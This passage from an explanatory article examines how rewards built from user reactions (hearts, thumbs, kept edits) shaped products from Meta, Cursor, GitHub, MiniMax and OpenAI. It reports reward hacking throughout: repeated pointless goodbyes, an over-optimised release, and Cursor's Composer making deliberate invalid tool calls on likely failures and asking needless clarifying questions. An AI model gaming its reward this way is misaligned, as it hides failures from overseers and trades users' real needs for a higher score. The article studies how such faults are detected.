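Hearts rose by somewhat less than the reward model predicted, though the gaps are within the margin of error. Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%. Those percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a Bradley-Terry model is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. If the loss were the same on every prompt, a loss of 0.07 points would mean that annotators preferred the original model's answer 52% of the time, and a loss of 0.25 points would mean 56%. So the higher weight did reduce helpfulness, but most users wouldn't notice the difference in a single answer.

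The test needed a huge number of prompts because hearts are so rare. A million prompts brought about 1,000 hearts for the original version and 1,097 for the version with weight 0.1. If each prompt is an independent trial, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000 \times (0.001097 \times 0.998903 + 0.001 \times 0.999)} \approx 46 \text{ hearts}$$

With a million prompts per group, the gain of 97 hearts is 2.1 standard errors, just above the usual significance threshold of 1.96, and the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 18.7%. With 100,000 prompts per group, the expected gain would be about 10 hearts and the standard error 14, so the gain would be indistinguishable from chance. The team would have needed about 1.7 million prompts per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 9.7% increase. The 28% increase is much more certain, at almost six standard errors.

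The calculation also overstates the evidence for the smaller result, because the team assigned whole users to groups rather than individual prompts. Some people give hearts freely and others never do, so extra prompts from the same person add less information than prompts from different people. If every user sent ten prompts and the correlation between a user's reactions was 0.02, the variance would grow by 18%, enough to push the 9.7% increase below the threshold.

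The hearts reward mainly made the chatbot more cheerful, and it used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The version with the higher weight on hearts sometimes got stuck saying goodbye. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times and got a farewell each time.

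In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. If that ratio held in the A/B test, the extra goodbyes would account for only about 2 of the 28 percentage points. Most of the gain must have come from something else, probably the warmer tone. The goodbyes were easy to recognise as reward hacking because they were useless, but it is much harder to decide whether a warmer tone is a real improvement for users or just a way of getting more hearts.

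Han and colleagues found the goodbyes by reading responses, because the hearts didn't reveal the problem. They reduced the problem by giving hearts a lower weight. At 0.1, goodbyes still became more common, but the chatbot didn't repeat them. They also suggest rewarding hearts only when a response already scores well for helpfulness. In their experiment, each reward had its own prompts, so pointless goodbyes on the hearts prompts weren't penalized for being unhelpful.

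### A release that scored too well

Meta's AI characters show how a reward can stop predicting what users do. Nie and colleagues ran a week-long A/B test of each release and measured two kinds of engagement. Breadth reflects how regularly people used the characters, and depth is the amount of activity among people who used them. Before a release, the team calculated how often the reward model scored the new version's response higher than the old version's. The table shows this win rate for the eight releases after the public launch, on prompts from real users and from internal testers.

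| Release | Win rate, user prompts | Win rate, internal prompts | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| V9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| V10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| V11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| V12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.1% | −2.9% |
| V13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| V14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| V15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

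V12, released in November 2024, had the highest win rate on user prompts and the worst result for depth. Its depth score fell by barely more than the 2.7-point margin of error, but every release around it had made clear gains. Nie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had pushed the model towards responses that the reward model couldn't judge reliably. A higher win rate usually accompanied larger gains, which made this exception hard to predict. The correlation between the win rate on user prompts and the gain in breadth is about 0.85 without V12 and 0.5 with it.

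The team now aims for a win rate of about 60% and treats 65% as a ceiling. The table only partly supports that ceiling, since V11 and V14 both exceeded it and were among the most successful releases. V14 also came after the team had adopted the rule. The team treats a large gap between the two win rates as another warning sign, and this distinguishes V12 more clearly. Its gap was 27 points, and no other release had a gap above 11. But there has been only one failure, so either threshold could be a coincidence.

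Most of V12's reward came from a preference model trained on paid annotators' choices, supplemented by predictions of users' behaviour. The team had trained models to predict hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down, written feedback and whether the user would send another message within ten minutes. Predicted thumbs-ups and continued conversations seemed promising because they generally matched the preference model on which versions were better. Their scores also trended upwards from version 7 to version 12, so they don't appear to have given any warning of the failure.

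Late and end-of-conversation reactions biased these predictions towards long answers and farewells, and Nie and colleagues found several other biases. One arose because a reward model could predict reactions from the type of task. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed greatly between, for example, romantic role-play and image generation. Suppose half of all rated messages come from role-play, where 90% of ratings are positive, and half from image requests, where 50% are. A model that gave every role-play message the same high score and every image the same low score would rank a liked message above a disliked one about 74% of the time, counting ties as half, without assessing quality. Some of the hearts model's 85% accuracy may have the same origin, since hearts were concentrated in a few kinds of conversation.

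The reward models also put too much weight on the user's earlier mood, which causes a similar problem. A user who has been thanking the character for several messages is likely to give the next reply a thumbs-up whether or not it's any good.

If the task or the mood raises the score of every reply to a prompt equally, the increase cancels out when training compares those replies. The risk is that a reply can raise its own score by making the conversation seem like a different kind. For example, a character that turns small talk into flirtation could get the higher score that romantic role-play receives, even if the user wanted small talk.

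The V12 failure was one reason the team kept predicted user reactions out of reinforcement learning and used them only to help rank samples for instruction tuning. This limits the effect of an error, because an overrated kind of response can't keep becoming more common as it can in reinforcement learning. The protection weakens if the process repeats many times. Han and colleagues also picked the best of only four responses, but did so over about 10,000 training steps, and the goodbyes still became more common.

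Nie and colleagues also track superficial features such as length, lists, emojis and stock phrases. They compare how often each appears in preferred and rejected responses, then check the model's own output after each stage of training. A feature that is much more common in preferred responses may soon become a habit. Habits can also come from the prompts. When the team removed all emojis from the text the reward model scored, the average number per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. The model was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation, so the team had to clean up the prompts as well.

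### Composer's broken tool calls

Coding products have a firmer signal, because a user who dislikes an edit can remove it. Cursor first used this for Tab, which suggests the next change as a programmer types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, a suggestion is worth

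$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when users are more than 25% likely to accept it. After training on a more elaborate version of this reward, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$, users accepted about as many suggestions as before.

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, can do much more than make a suggestion or stay silent, so it is harder to score every action fairly. Jackson and colleagues report that kept edits rose and dissatisfied follow-ups fell, each by 2 to 3%, and that waiting time fell by 10.3%. They give no sample sizes or margins of error, and kept edits and follow-ups are the kind of reaction that Cursor trained on.

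The training also taught Composer a way to avoid being penalized for failed tasks. Composer uses tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call. Because failing a task lowered the reward and a discarded example had no effect, Composer learned to make invalid tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

Cursor describes these calls as deliberate, but training could produce the same pattern without the model planning it. Each penalised failure makes the model less likely to make an honest attempt at that sort of task and more likely to do something else. Broken calls are never penalised, so they become more common. This selection bias is especially damaging because the model's own behaviour determines which feedback is missing. Cursor fixed it by counting broken calls as failures.

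The other habit was asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits. Suppose an edit that the user keeps earns 1 point, an edit that the user rejects loses 1 point, and a question scores zero. If an edit has a 40% chance of success, attempting it earns −0.2 points on average, so asking a question scores better. Asking makes sense when the request is ambiguous and the answer would help, but it scores just as well when the request is clear and the task is difficult. Jackson and colleagues say that because of a quirk in their reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a fix, the share of responses with edits would have fallen sharply, but they were monitoring it, noticed the decline and changed the reward.

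Meta's thumbs-up predictions had the opposite fault. Users rarely give a clarifying question a thumbs-up, so the models scored questions too low. In both products, the user had nothing to judge yet when the assistant asked its question, so the company's scoring rule determined whether training produced too many questions or too few.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when the users are real. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but people trying to finish their work will object, so each hack becomes a bug report. This argument is good for code that doesn't run, but weaker when users can't see the fault, as with the failed flight bookings in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, or when they enjoy it, as many did with GPT-4o. Even at Cursor, the evidence in the second case came from the company's own monitoring, which showed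 a falling edit rate.

### What the reactions missed

User reactions best predicted further reactions of the same kind. Predicted heart reactions tracked actual ones, and users who liked the new GPT-4o in tests kept coming back to it. Reactions were much less informative about accuracy, whether an assistant should have asked a question, and how people would feel after seeing the same behaviour many times.

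A company can choose a reaction that is closer to what it wants, but each can be increased in ways the company doesn't want. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company originally aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate with Copilot, which completes code. This could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. If users accept 60% of five-character suggestions and 30% of sixty-character ones, the short ones have a higher acceptance rate but save an average of only 3 characters per suggestion shown, compared with 18 for the long ones.

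GitHub also began to optimise for the number of characters that users accept and keep. Its new model raised that number by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. But an early version trained with reinforcement learning wrote longer completions padded with comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments and now tracks several measures.

Some companies have moved away from ordinary users' reactions. MiniMax's *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live* describes training for a role-play app, where training on raw signals such as likes and session length led models to imitate clickbait or become bland. MiniMax now collects reactions from hired annotators who use the app as customers would. It adjusts for how active the annotators are and when they use the app, and discards positive reactions to responses that fail a basic quality check. It also stops training when the variety of responses drops,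 because its models often overfit by the second pass through the data. MiniMax found that session length predicted satisfaction much better than the number of messages did. However, paid annotators can't leave as freely as customers, so this finding may not fully apply to customers.

MiniMax also found that a better model can lose an A/B test. Long-term users had grown attached to particular characters, and some objected when an update changed how a character spoke. Engagement can therefore fall after a release because users dislike the change, as well as because of the new model's quality. Habit can't easily explain V12's results, however, because the releases just before and after it also changed the characters and did well.

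The companies discovered their problems in different ways.

| Product | Fault | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Flattery | Testers' doubts, then public complaints |
| Meta AI | Pointless goodbyes | Researchers reading responses |
| Meta's AI characters | Over-optimised V12 | A/B test of engagement |
| Composer | Questions in place of edits | Monitoring of the edit rate |

In every case, the evidence came from something other than the score that training was raising. For V12, an A/B test was enough because it measured how much people used the characters, while the reward predicted which replies they would prefer. For ChatGPT, the A/B test relied on much the same signal as the new reward and agreed with it. A/B tests are therefore most useful when they measure something that training hasn't optimised.

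People who read many responses can also notice a habit that no metric covers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began filling their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. The cause was a reward for style, not user reactions. OpenAI had trained the models to adopt a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, and its reward tended to score responses higher if they mentioned these creatures. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the investigation.

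The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its mentions of goblins, so a Nerdy response was about 78 times as likely as any other to mention them. The habit also spread to responses without that personality, which OpenAI thinks happened partly because it reused the models' own responses as training examples. A product that applies a user-reaction reward only to certain conversations, as Meta did with hearts, may therefore see the rewarded behaviour in other conversations too.

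OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured mentions of goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. Employees noticed goblin mentions again when they tested it as a coding assistant, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to avoid them.
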